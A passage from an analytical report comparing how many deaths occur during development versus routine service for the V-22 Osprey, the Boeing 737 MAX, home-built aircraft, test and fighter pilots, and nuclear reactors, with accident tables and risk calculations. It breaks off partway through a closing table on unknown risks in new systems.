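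### Old faults and new parts in the Osprey fleet

At Marana, the crew descended at more than twice the permitted rate with little forward speed. The right rotor sank into its own turbulent downwash and lost lift, which can also happen to helicopters. Engineers later added a warning light and a voice alert for fast descents. In the December crash, a bundle of wires rubbed against a hydraulic line until the line leaked. The pilots tried eight times to reset the flight controls, and each time an undiscovered software error slowed the aircraft. Engineers later rerouted the wires and hydraulic lines.

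John Pike, a defence analyst, told The Cipher Brief that the loss rate fell sharply after engineers dealt with the problem behind the Marana crash, and that the later losses were ordinary accidents caused by mechanical and human failings. The flight hours support his first claim. His second is harder to accept for the June 2022 crash, because Marine Ospreys had had 16 similar clutch problems since 2010 and kept flying with a known fault, as the Shuttle had with its booster seals.

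The Osprey's accident rate has not fallen steadily in service either. *Osprey Aircraft* (GAO, 2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found 18 serious accidents in the fiscal years 2023 and 2024. An accident was serious if it caused a death, a permanent disability, a long hospital stay, at least $600,000 of damage or the loss of an aircraft. According to Moldafsky's testimony to Congress, also titled *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), the Marine Corps averaged 13.9 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in those two years, up from 8.6 in the previous eight. The Air Force's average rose from 50.6 to 88.7. With only 18 accidents, chance may explain part of the increase.

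SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), a commentary on a defence website, objects that GAO chose a short and alarming period. It reports 2.56 accidents in the most severe class per 100,000 flight hours for Marine Ospreys from 2015 to 2024, compared with 2.67 for all Marine Corps aviation. Both findings can be true because GAO also counted less severe accidents, and the worst figures came from the Air Force, whose Osprey had the highest serious accident rate of 37 aircraft types in five of the nine years GAO examined.

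Investigators had identified 242 causes for the serious accidents, often several for one accident. According to Moldafsky, 138 were human errors during operations and 73 were failures of the airframe, engine or other systems. In June 2025 the programme still had 28 unresolved risk assessments specific to the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years.

The Navy's review, released the same week as GAO's, reached similar conclusions about the delays. Newsday reports that the Osprey's potentially catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than 10 years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft. According to Defense One (2025), the review found that the risk had been growing since the aircraft entered service, and some planned fixes run until 2034. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy command responsible for the aircraft, nevertheless reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under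 established controls and announced 32 recommendations. GAO's five recommendations were all still open in July 2026.

Tiny impurities in the steel can crack a gear in the Osprey's gearbox, and The Air Current reports that most such failures happened early in the gears' lives. A 15-year-old Osprey with a new gear can therefore have the kind of failure typical of new equipment, so the Navy put extra restrictions on aircraft whose gears had few hours. A cleaner steel should cut the risk of these failures by 85%, according to a 2024 assessment, but that would still leave more than one expected catastrophic failure per million flight hours.

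### The 737 MAX: no deaths in testing, 346 in service

The 737 MAX first flew in January 2016 and entered airline service in May 2017. Nobody died in its flight tests. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157. Development therefore accounts for none of these 346 deaths, and later deaths in service could not raise its share above zero.

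Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

A crash of this kind required a false reading and a crew that did not recover from it:

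P(crash per flight) = P(false reading) × P(crew does not recover, given a false reading)

Certification tests were poorly suited to measuring either probability. False readings are known to have set off MCAS on three of the roughly 500,000 flights before regulators grounded the fleet, or about one in 170,000. One of these was on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and that crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. At the same rate, 2,000 test flights would have had a 1.2% chance of encountering even one such failure. A 95% chance would have required about 500,000 flights.

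Engineers can cause a rare failure deliberately instead of waiting for one. Boeing tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that these tests had left out the sensor failure that would cause it. A real failure also set off a vibrating control column and misleading speed and altitude warnings. The simulator crews faced only the movement of the tail, so the problem was easier for them to recognise than it was for the airline crews.

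Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. Its flight manual did not describe MCAS, so the Lion Air pilots had to diagnose a system they had not heard of. Flight tests had also led Boeing to make the hazard worse. They showed undesirable handling at low speed, so Boeing allowed MCAS to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, instead of 0.6.

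Overall, the 737 MAX crashed about once in every 250,000 flights, a rate that is hard to detect in a test programme but intolerable for an airliner. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The Space Shuttle's early risk per flight was an estimated 25,000 times higher, yet its four test flights did not reveal it. Whether testing reveals a hazard depends on how many tests there are relative to how often the hazard occurs, and on how closely the test conditions match those in service.

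### Home-built aeroplanes: thousands of separate test phases

Americans may build their own aircraft, usually from a kit, and fly them under an experimental certificate. The builder must first complete a test period, generally 25 or 40 flight hours depending on the engine and propeller, away from crowded areas and without passengers. The owner then records in the logbook that the aircraft is controllable and safe to operate. That entry clearly separates each aircraft's development from its routine use.

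The NTSB's 2012 study of these aircraft, *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft*, combined detailed investigations of 224 accidents from 2011 with ten years of accident records and a survey of owners and builders. It compared home-built aircraft with similar factory-built aircraft used for similar kinds of private flying.

Home-builts made up nearly 10% of the US general aviation fleet, which excludes airliners and military aircraft. They accounted for about 15% of the fleet's accidents in 2011 and 21% of its fatal ones. Per aircraft, their accident rate was about 1.6 times that of the rest of the fleet, and their fatal accident rate was about 2.4 times as high. The gap per flight hour is probably wider, because home-builts tend to fly less.

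Home-built aircraft had a much larger proportion of their accidents early in the aircraft's life than the comparison group did. Engine failure and loss of control in flight were the most common problems, while structural failures were uncommon. Early accidents are unsurprising, because a home-built's first flight tests the assembly as well as the design, and the pilot may never have flown the type before.

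Accidents were also common soon after an aircraft changed hands. In 14 of the 224 cases (6%), a new owner was making a first flight in a used home-built. If one in ten of the roughly 33,000 home-builts changed hands that year and each aircraft made 50 flights, about one in 240 first flights by new owners would have ended in an accident, compared with about one in 7,900 other flights. Even if every aircraft had changed hands, the accident rate on new owners' first flights would be about three times the rate on other flights.

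Those 14 accidents count as routine use if the aircraft had completed their tests, but the pilots were still learning to fly them. The hazard depends on the pilot's experience with the aircraft as well as the aircraft's age.

Home-builts also spend a larger share of their flying in testing than airliners do. If Boeing tests a type for 5,000 hours and airlines then fly it for 50 million, testing is 0.01% of the total, and each additional aircraft sold makes that share smaller. A home-built that flies 40 test hours in a life of 1,000 spends 4% of its flying in testing, and building more aircraft does not change that share. Under the power law of reliability growth described earlier, the first 4% of flying hours would contain 4% of the failures if nothing improved (β = 1), and 20% if β were 0.5 and owners kept fixing faults throughout the aircraft's life. Owners can share what they learn about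 a kit, but finding a badly fitted fuel line in one aircraft does not help anyone find a different mistake in another.

### How many test pilots died

Ken Ellis, a British aviation writer, spent 20 years researching his country's test pilots. He told Tedeschi, in *A Most Hazardous Occupation*, that his two books profile 377 of them from 1910 onwards, and that 101 (27%) died while testing prototypes or newly built production aircraft. Deaths peaked during the Second World War and the Cold War, and at the time of the interview Britain had not lost a test pilot this century.

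The 27% may be too high or too low for test pilots in general, because Ellis did not profile all of them and a fatal crash may have made a pilot more likely to appear in the records. The total also leaves out the observers and engineers who died on the same flights.

Bracey (2020), in the Royal Air Force Museum article *Test pilots*, gives a much higher figure for the 1950s, with test pilots dying "at a rate of about one a week", but cites no source. *Service Before Self*, a 2010 article in the magazine Occupational Health & Safety, dates the weekly deaths to the two World Wars instead, also without a source. It puts the rate in 2010 at one death every two to three years.

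One death a week throughout the 1950s would mean about 520 deaths, five times as many as Ellis found in more than a century of British testing. The claim could be true of Britain alone only if his books omitted most of the deaths. At least 13 people died in 1948 at the Californian test base where the X-15 later flew, or about one every four weeks. That was a bad year at one of the world's busiest test centres. A weekly death across all countries is possible, but neither article gives evidence for it.

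### Fighter pilots in the same years

Life insurers charged pilots extra, so actuaries collected death rates for different flying jobs. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1956) gives the following rates for US Air Force pilots, in aviation deaths per 1,000 pilots per year.

| Assignment | 1954 | 1953–54 | 1951–54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot | 26.0 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
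| Helicopter pilot | 19.0 | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| Bomber pilot | 6.3 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

It is unclear from the table whether the rates include combat deaths, and the Korean War lasted until July 1953. But the fighter rate was almost as high in 1954, so combat cannot be the main reason for the high rates. Naval aviators under 25 faced a similar danger, with a rate of 27.9 in 1955, compared with 10.9 for all naval aviators. US airline pilots died at a rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 per year in the same period.

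Ellis's 27% covers whole careers, so it can't be compared directly with the fighter pilots' 27 per 1,000, which covers one year. If the 377 test pilots spent an average of ten years in test flying, their death rate was 101 in 3,770 pilot-years, or about 27 per 1,000 a year. If they averaged five years, it was about 54 per 1,000. At a constant 27 per 1,000, a fighter pilot who flew for ten years would have had a 24% chance of dying in an aircraft. Test flying may therefore have been no more dangerous than flying fighters in the early 1950s, or twice as dangerous, depending on how long test pilots' careers typically lasted.

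The weekly claim may have started as a figure for military flying that someone applied to test flying, though that is only a guess. At the fighter rate of 27 deaths per 1,000 pilots per year, an air force with about 1,900 fighter pilots would lose about one a week.

Because there are few test pilots, their share of all flying deaths is limited, even if their job is unusually dangerous. Suppose an air force has 200 test pilots, with 54 deaths per 1,000 a year, and 10,000 other pilots, who die at the 1955 naval average of 10.9 per 1,000. On average, about 11 test pilots and 109 other pilots would die each year. A test pilot would be five times as likely to die as another pilot, but test pilots would account for only 9% of the deaths.

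## Nuclear power: many early core accidents, most deaths in service

A chain reaction in the core of a nuclear reactor heats the fuel, usually uranium, which can melt or burst if it gets too hot. This happened in six experimental and prototype reactors between 1952 and 1969, and in four accidents at commercial power stations, the last at Fukushima in 2011. Development therefore accounts for 60% of the core accidents, but for about 18% of the deaths soon after an accident, and for far less than 1% of all deaths if projected cancer deaths are included.

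Chernobyl accounts for most of the deaths on any of these counts, so the split between development and routine use depends heavily on how one classifies a test at a working power station.

The counts cover power reactors and civilian reactor research. They leave out weapons programmes, reactors for ships and aircraft, and ordinary industrial accidents such as falls.

### Ten core accidents

| Accident | Date | What happened | Phase |
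|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, Canada | December 1952 | Severe fuel damage in a research reactor | Development |
| EBR-I, Idaho | November 1955 | Nearly half the core melted during an experiment | Development |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment, California | July 1959 | Fuel melted in an experimental reactor | Development |
| SL-1, Idaho | January 1961 | A power surge and steam explosion destroyed a prototype | Development |
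| Fermi 1, Michigan | October 1966 | Fuel melted in a demonstration reactor | Development |
| Chapelcross, Scotland | May 1967 | Fuel melted in a power reactor | Routine use |
| Lucens, Switzerland | January 1969 | Fuel failed in an experimental reactor | Development |
| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | March 1979 | Part of the core melted | Routine use |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | April 1986 | A power surge and explosions destroyed the reactor | Routine use |
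| Fukushima Daiichi, Japan | March 2011 | Three cores largely melted after a tsunami | Routine use |

Some of the early accidents were experiments that went further than planned. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes one in which engineers ran the EBR-I reactor without coolant flow to study how its power would rise. When they tried to stop it, someone activated the slow, motor-driven control rods instead of the fast shutdown system. The delay of at most two seconds was long enough to melt much of the core. Nobody received more than a trivial dose of radiation.

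The table excludes reactors that engineers damaged on purpose. In 1954 a team in Idaho set out to melt about 4% of the fuel plates in BORAX-I, a temporary reactor it was about to dismantle. The surge released 135 megajoules instead of the predicted 80, and the explosion threw the one-ton control rod mechanism about 30 feet into the air. In 1962 a similar test, SPERT, ended in an unexpected steam explosion.

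| What is counted | Development accidents | All accidents | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten accidents in the table | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Each Fukushima reactor separately | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Without NRX and Lucens, where melting is disputed | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| With two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent, France | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| With BORAX-I and SPERT | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| With the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1 in routine use | 4 | 10 | 40% |
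| With Chernobyl in development | 7 | 10 | 70% |

The Saint-Laurent accidents, in 1969 and 1980, damaged fuel at a commercial power station, but many lists omit them. The Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1 belong in development because both were built to find out whether a new type of reactor would work. CleanTechnica's *Is Nuclear Power As Safe As The BBC Claims?* (2020), an article on an advocacy site, classes them as commercial because both sold electricity.

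### How often power reactors have melted down

Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated that power reactors had one core melt for every 3,704 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Their longer paper, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, divides the four accidents at commercial stations by the 14,766 reactor-years that power reactors had accumulated by the end of 2011. It counts Fukushima once because one earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. With only four accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442.

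Other definitions give higher rates. CleanTechnica counts 11 meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 1,800. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one every 1,900, but warns that most of them happened early and many were at experimental reactors, so the rate depends heavily on the period chosen.

No comparable total of reactor-years is available for the experimental reactors. To match the commercial rate with six accidents, they would have needed to run for about 22,000 reactor-years by 1969, more than power reactors had accumulated by 2011. If 200 experimental reactors had each run for 15 years, the rate would have been one accident in 500 reactor-years, about seven times the commercial rate. Experimental reactors were therefore probably much more likely than commercial ones to have a core accident per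 year of operation, although the size of the difference is a guess.

Early risk assessments gave lower accident rates for commercial reactors than the later record, as NASA's did for the Space Shuttle. The Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. If that rate had applied worldwide, the chance of four or more accidents by 2011 would have been less than 1%. However, the study covered American designs, and only one of the four accidents was American. Even if the study was right, the chance of at least one accident in the 3,731 US reactor-years was 17%.

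Rose and Sweeting also forecast about three core melts in 25 years with 443 reactors in operation, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.7. No further core melt was known by March 2026, after roughly 6,300 more reactor-years. At their central rate, the chance of going that long without a core melt was about 18%, so the period is too short to refute the forecast.

### Seven deaths in development

SL-1 was a small prototype reactor that the US Army was testing as a source of power for remote bases. On 3 January 1961, after about two years of operation, three men were preparing to restart it following a maintenance shutdown. The evidence suggests that one of them pulled the central control rod out by hand as fast as he could. Power rose to about 20,000 megawatts in a reactor designed for 3, and the steam explosion lifted the reactor vessel about nine feet. Two of the men died at once and the third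 two hours later.

The other development deaths came from criticality accidents, in which a chain reaction starts or grows unintentionally. Anyone nearby can receive a fatal dose of radiation in less than a second. McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed 60 such accidents, including SL-1. Research reactors and experiments had 38 accidents, which killed 12 people, and plants that processed nuclear material had 22, which killed nine. Five of the 12 research deaths were at weapons laboratories. Excluding those five and the three SL-1 deaths already counted leaves four.

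- **Vinča, Yugoslavia, 1958 (one death).** Researchers were raising the level of heavy water in an unshielded assembly of uranium rods. Two radiation detectors had reached their maximum reading and stayed there while the power kept climbing. The researchers realised what was happening only when one of them smelled ozone. All six people present received severe doses, and one died.
- **Kurchatov Institute, Moscow, 1971 (two deaths).** A team had finished measuring how many fuel rods would sustain a chain reaction when packed closely together. The supervisor ordered the water drained through a fast valve. The plastic plate under the rods sagged, and the rods fanned out into a more reactive arrangement. A technician died after five days and the supervisor after 15.
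- **Buenos Aires, 1983 (one death).** A technician with 14 years of experience was rearranging fuel alone and had not drained the water from the tank, as the rules required. He survived for two days.

The fatal accidents at Vinča and Buenos Aires did no reported damage to the equipment, while the EBR-I accident destroyed much of the core but hurt no one. The number of damaged cores is therefore a poor guide to deaths in nuclear research. The people who died were working within a few metres of the fuel, often by hand.

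### Deaths in service

At Chernobyl, 31 people died in the weeks after the accident, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. One died in the explosion, one of a coronary thrombosis and one of burns the same morning. The other 28 died later in treatment centres. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, cites a finding that 134 plant staff and emergency workers had acute radiation syndrome. It also reports that 19 of the survivors had died by 2006, but from various causes, so the figure of 31 does not include them.

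Development accounts for seven of the 38 early deaths (18%), and Chernobyl for the other 31. If only SL-1 is counted as a development accident, the share falls to 9% (3 of 34).

Some later deaths have a fairly direct link to radiation. In 2005 the radiation expert Fred Mettler told RFE/RL that about 4,000 people who were children at the time of the Chernobyl accident had developed thyroid cancer and 9 to 15 of them had died. At Fukushima, the authorities have recognised 17 workers' illnesses as work-related, and at least two of those workers died, according to Adnkronos' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation*. Recognition entitles a worker or family to compensation but does not prove that radiation caused the illness. Adding 15 thyroid cancer deaths and these two workers lowers development's share of deaths to 13% (7 of 55).

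Nobody at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness, but evacuation was dangerous for old and ill people. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) reports 3,810 deaths indirectly linked to the disaster by the end of 2025, and cites the strain of long evacuations. This total covers the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident together, so it is an upper limit on deaths from the nuclear evacuation. It is about a fifth of the 19,782 deaths that Japan's Reconstruction Agency (2026) gives for the whole disaster.

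| What is counted | Development deaths | All deaths | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 7 | 38 | 18% |
| Early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths | 7 | 4,038 | 0.17% |
| Early deaths and 9,000 projected cancer deaths | 7 | 9,038 | 0.08% |
| Early deaths and all 3,810 indirect deaths in Japan | 7 | 3,848 | 0.18% |
| Early deaths, 9,000 cancer deaths and the 3,810 in Japan | 7 | 12,848 | 0.05% |

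If the nuclear evacuation caused only a tenth of the indirect deaths in Japan, development's share of deaths would be 1.7%, excluding projected cancers. The share is therefore small with or without the cancer projections, as long as deaths caused by the evacuation are included.

### What the cancer projections assume

The projection of about 4,000 deaths covers the people who received the highest doses from Chernobyl. The figure of up to 9,000, from a World Health Organization report described in UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*, includes a larger population with lower doses. In its simplest form, a projection of this kind multiplies three numbers:

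expected extra deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

Suppose a million people each receive 10 millisieverts, a few years' worth of natural background radiation. At a commonly used risk of 5% per sievert, this would cause 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 extra cancer deaths. If about 200,000 of these people would have died of cancer anyway, the increase is 0.25%, which is too small for any study to reliably separate from the effects of smoking, diet or better diagnosis.

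The risk figure comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombings of 1945, many of whom received much higher doses in an instant. Applying it to small doses assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, which is known as the linear no-threshold model. The projections are too high if small doses delivered slowly do less harm than the model assumes, and too low if they do more. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, declined in its 2008 report to project deaths among people with low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

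Even for thyroid cancer, the clearest late effect of the Chernobyl accident, doctors cannot tell with certainty whether radiation caused a particular case. UNSCEAR (2017) estimated that radiation caused about a quarter (range 7% to 50%) of the cases among people who were children or adolescents in the affected areas at the time and were not evacuated.

The comparison is also uneven because the service total includes projected cancer deaths and the development total does not. Very little radioactivity escaped from the SL-1 building, so that accident would add few cancer deaths. The experimental reactors would need to have caused about 440 cancer deaths to raise development's share from 0.17% to 10%. That seems unlikely, but nobody has projected cancer deaths for all of these reactors on the same basis as the service total.

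### Was Chernobyl a test or an accident in service?

Chernobyl's fourth reactor had been supplying electricity for more than two years when operators began to shut it down for maintenance in April 1986. The station used the shutdown for an electrical test (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2002). If the station lost outside power, its cooling pumps would have no power until diesel generators started. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam supply stopped, could power the pumps in the meantime.

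The test team treated this as a question about the electrical equipment and did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for the reactor. The plan required operators to switch off the emergency cooling system. When reactor power fell far below the intended level, the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. This type of reactor could become more reactive as its cooling water turned to steam, which made it unstable at low power. Early on 26 April, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

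This was arguably a development accident, because the operators were testing whether a safety feature worked, which they should have known before the reactor entered service. A test the previous year had failed because the turbine's voltage dropped too quickly. The operators had also put the reactor into a condition that normal operation would have avoided.

But the phase depends on the system's status, as with the XB-70, and the operator had declared the reactor ready years earlier. Power stations, like airliners, are tested throughout their working lives. A rule based on what people were doing at the time, if applied consistently, would also reclassify SL-1, where the crew were doing maintenance on a prototype.

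| Rule | Early deaths in development | With 4,000 projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| By the reactor's status: Chernobyl in routine use | 7 of 38 (18%) | 7 of 4,038 (0.17%) |
| Chernobyl moved to development, and nothing else | 38 of 38 (100%) | 4,038 of 4,038 (100%) |
| By activity: Chernobyl in development, SL-1 in routine use | 35 of 38 (92%) | 4,035 of 4,038 (99.9%) |

Chernobyl also fits better under routine use because of its size and location. The accident exposed so many people because the plant was a full-sized commercial station with a town beside it, whereas EBR-I and BORAX-I were small reactors at a remote site in Idaho. Few developers run trials on full-sized equipment beside a town, so Chernobyl is a poor guide to how many people a new technology might kill in testing. It is still good evidence that a test on a system in service can be more dangerous than the system's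 normal operation.

### What including weapons programmes would change

Weapons researchers had fatal criticality accidents before anyone built a nuclear power station. In August 1945 a man at Los Alamos was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium sphere when one slipped from his hand, and he died 28 days later. The following May another researcher was lowering a beryllium shell over the same sphere, using a screwdriver to hold up one edge. The assembly became critical, and he died nine days later.

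If we included all the criticality deaths in McLaughlin and colleagues' review, counting research deaths as development and processing deaths as routine use, development's share of early deaths would rise from 18% to 23% (12 of 52). Six of the nine processing deaths were at weapons sites. The other three were at plants that handled reactor fuel, one in Rhode Island in 1964 and two at Tokai-mura, Japan, in 1999. The Tokai-mura workers poured seven batches of uranium solution into a vessel whose shape allowed a chain reaction, instead of using the narrow columns specified in the approved procedure. Adding only the three deaths at fuel plants to routine use would lower development's share from 18% to 17% (7 of 41).

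Weapons programmes also had reactor accidents. One was the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for bombs. Adding it to the list of core accidents would lower development's share from 60% to 55% (6 of 11). A full count for nuclear weapons would be very different, because their intended use includes war, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people.

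The record of processing plants is a useful example of learning, although most of it concerns weapons. McLaughlin and colleagues found no criticality accidents in the first decade of work with large quantities of material. Around 1960 there was about one a year in each of the United States and Russia, and later about one every ten years. Production had grown faster than attention to safety. The later fall probably came from new safety rules and closer attention by managers. By 1968 Russian plants had also replaced more than 95% of their vessels with ones shaped to make a chain reaction much harder to start. The power law of reliability growth cannot reproduce this rise and fall with a single value of β.

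### Whether accidents became rarer with experience

Four core melts are too few to show whether power companies learned from experience, so Rose and Sweeting added less serious events from two public lists. They took 16 events from the Guardian's list, all at level 2 or above on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool listed 99 events, using a US definition that includes any event that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. Rose and Sweeting then modelled how the number of events per reactor-year changed as reactor-years accumulated.

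In the Guardian's list, the rate settled at about one event per 1,000 reactor-years after the first 500 and showed no clear improvement, but in Sovacool's list it fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. If reactors had accumulated 100 to 500 reactor-years by 1963, that fall implies a β of about 0.7 to 0.8, near or beyond the slow end of the range that the US Department of Defense reports for military equipment.

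Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger dataset of 174 events and measured severity by INES level, radiation released and cost in dollars. They found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1950s onwards, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then stayed at about 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year. A later version of the dataset covers more than 200 accidents (Hakner, 2016, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*).

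An earlier analysis, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), found a similar pattern in yearly totals. Civil nuclear incidents averaged 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, and just over 2 a year afterwards. The increase is hard to interpret because the number of reactors was growing. After Chernobyl, incidents fell while the number of reactors stayed level or rose slightly, so the rate per reactor dropped by at least 40%.

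These results are not independent, because more than one study uses Sovacool's data. The data also depend on which events get reported. The IAEA keeps event reports public for only 12 months, so researchers rely on newspapers, regulators and other collections. Rose and Sweeting found that the United States had about four times as many recorded events per reactor-year as other countries. American reactors may have had more accidents, or American regulators and journalists may have recorded a larger share of them. If reporting improved over time, the true accident rate fell faster than the lists show.

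How an accident is defined also affects what counts as improvement. A $50,000 threshold includes equipment damage that would never threaten the public, while a count of core melts leaves out nearly all the events an operator could learn from. Wheatley and colleagues also argue that INES levels don't match the damage accidents cause well, since Fukushima would need a level of about 11 to reflect its cost.

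Their cost data show why losses may not fall even when the accident rate does. After Three Mile Island, moderately expensive accidents became less common, but the most extreme ones became more costly relative to the rest. Fukushima accounted for about 60% of the total cost of the 174 events, and it happened in the sixth decade of nuclear power, after most of the measured improvement in the accident rate.

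## What determines the split across the cases

The table below compares the cases. It gives deaths by the main count for each case, with a range covering the other classifications discussed so far. Crewed spaceflight includes the Soyuz and Shuttle crews and the X-15 pilot, who also appear in other rows, so adding up a column would count some deaths more than once.

| Case | Development deaths | Service deaths | Development share | Range | Accidents or losses in development | Choice that matters most |
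|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight (crew) | 7 | 17 | 29% | 6% to 88% | 5 of 8 fatal accidents (63%) | Whether the Shuttle ever left development |
| Soyuz (crew) | 1 | 3 | 25% | 25% to 100% | 1 of 2 fatal flights (50%) | Whether the space-station version was still on trial |
| Space Shuttle (crew) | 0 | 14 | 0% | 0% to 100% | 0 of 2 vehicles lost | Whether NASA's declaration ended development |
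| Uncrewed rockets (lowest tolls) | 93 | 69 | 57% | 13% to 86% | First flights: 5% to 11% of failed launches | Whether to include the R-16 missile |
| X-15 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% or 100% | 1 of 1 aircraft destroyed | Whether carrying experiments was routine use |
| XB-70 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0% or 100% | 1 of 1 aircraft destroyed | Whether a publicity flight was development |
| V-22 Osprey | 30 | 33 | 48% | 11% to 48% | 3 of 13 fatal accidents (23%) | Whether development ended at first delivery |
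| Boeing 737 MAX | 0 | 346 | 0% | 0% | 0 of 2 aircraft lost | None |
| Nuclear power (early deaths) | 7 | 31 | 18% | 0.05% to 100% | 6 of 10 core accidents (60%) | Chernobyl's phase, and whether to count projected cancers |

Five factors largely explain the gaps between the rows.

### Exposure after testing, or none at all

Marine Ospreys have flown at least 12 hours in service for every hour flown in development. Each development hour was at least 17 times as deadly, so development killed more people (30) than Marine service has (21). The 737 MAX made about 500,000 flights before regulators grounded it. If Boeing made 2,000 test flights, there were 250 service flights for each one. Even if a test flight had been 17 times as deadly as a service flight, testing would have accounted for only about 6% of expected deaths.

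This dilution is weaker for home-built aeroplanes, because each one has its own test phase.

The extreme case is a cancelled aircraft such as the XB-70, which never entered service. If the Pentagon had cancelled the Osprey in December 2000, when 30 people had died and the fleet was grounded, development would still account for 100% of its deaths, even though its test record would be the same as it is now.

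### How many people one accident can reach

Some of the differences come from the number of people near the machine when it fails.

| Case | Share of fatal accidents in development | Deaths per fatal accident, development | Deaths per fatal accident, service | Share of deaths in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight | 63% | 1.4 | 5.7 | 29% |
| Osprey | 23% | 10 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Uncrewed rockets (lowest tolls) | 57% | 11.6 | 11.5 | 57% |

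In spaceflight, development's share of deaths is less than half its share of accidents because test crews are small. For the Osprey, development's share of deaths is double its share of accidents, mainly because one test flight carried passengers.

For rockets the two shares are the same, perhaps partly because ground crews fuel and prepare a rocket in much the same way whether or not the launch is a test. But the match also depends on using the lowest death tolls. With the highest tolls, development accidents killed 54 people on average, mainly because of the R-16 accident.

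Nuclear power has the widest gap between deaths in development and deaths in routine use. The six core accidents in development killed three people, and the four in routine use killed 31 soon afterwards. Fewer people died in development partly because the early reactors were smaller and often remote.

### When one event supplies most of the deaths

By 25 April 1986, nuclear power had caused seven early deaths, all in development. The Chernobyl accident the next day cut the share of deaths that occurred in development from 100% to 18%. No one could have predicted this drop from the earlier deaths, which came from small experiments and one prototype.

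Leaving out the deadliest accident in each case gives a rough measure of this dependence. The development share rises from 18% to 100% for nuclear power and from 29% to 41% for crewed spaceflight. It falls from 57% to 36% for uncrewed rockets and from 48% to 25% for the Osprey. The share changes least for crewed spaceflight because no spacecraft accident has killed more than seven crew, while an accident at a power station can kill many more people.

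### How fast the hazard falls

Soyuz lost crews on its first and tenth crewed flights and on none of the next 147. The Shuttle lost crews on its 25th and 113th flights. If engineers remove the worst faults quickly, deaths cluster near the start, though not necessarily before the operator declares the system ready.

The hazard falls only if somebody fixes what goes wrong. The Osprey had risks that went unresolved for a long time. The Navy's review, quoted by The Air Current, found that they were "often identified but not actively worked to closure".

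Programme staff gave a different reason for the Osprey's high accident rate, according to Breaking Defense (2025). They said it is a first-generation tiltrotor with parts so expensive that damage to them pushes an accident into a more serious category. That could explain why its rate is higher than other aircraft's, but it doesn't explain the rise in 2023 and 2024 well, because the Osprey was already a first-generation tiltrotor before then.

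### Risks that analysts miss in a new system

The most direct attempt to measure early hazard across several technologies is the NASA-funded work by Benjamin and colleagues, cited earlier for its Shuttle estimates. They wanted to know how much to add to a calculated risk before a system's first flight. A probabilistic risk assessment leaves out unknown risks and gives too little weight to underappreciated ones, such as the failure of the Shuttle's booster seals. NASA's safety advisory panel had warned in 2014 that the actual risk of NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule could be significantly higher than calculated, especially on early flights.

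Their basic measure is the total risk at the start divided by the part that came from known risks, though they could not calculate this ratio the same way for every system. A ratio of 1 means the analysts missed nothing important.

One comparison for the Shuttle sets the retrospective risk estimates against the same estimates recalculated as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened. The ratio between the two was about 5 just before Challenger and had fallen only to about 3 by the 87th flight.

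Most older rockets never had a risk assessment, so their risk had to be estimated from their failures. The early failure rate was based on the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. The American Atlas reached ten in only 19 launches, a failure rate of 53%. The known risk appears to have been estimated by tracing the slow decline in later failures back to the first launch.

| System | What they compared | Approximate ratio |
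|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | Early failure rate with the later trend | 10 |
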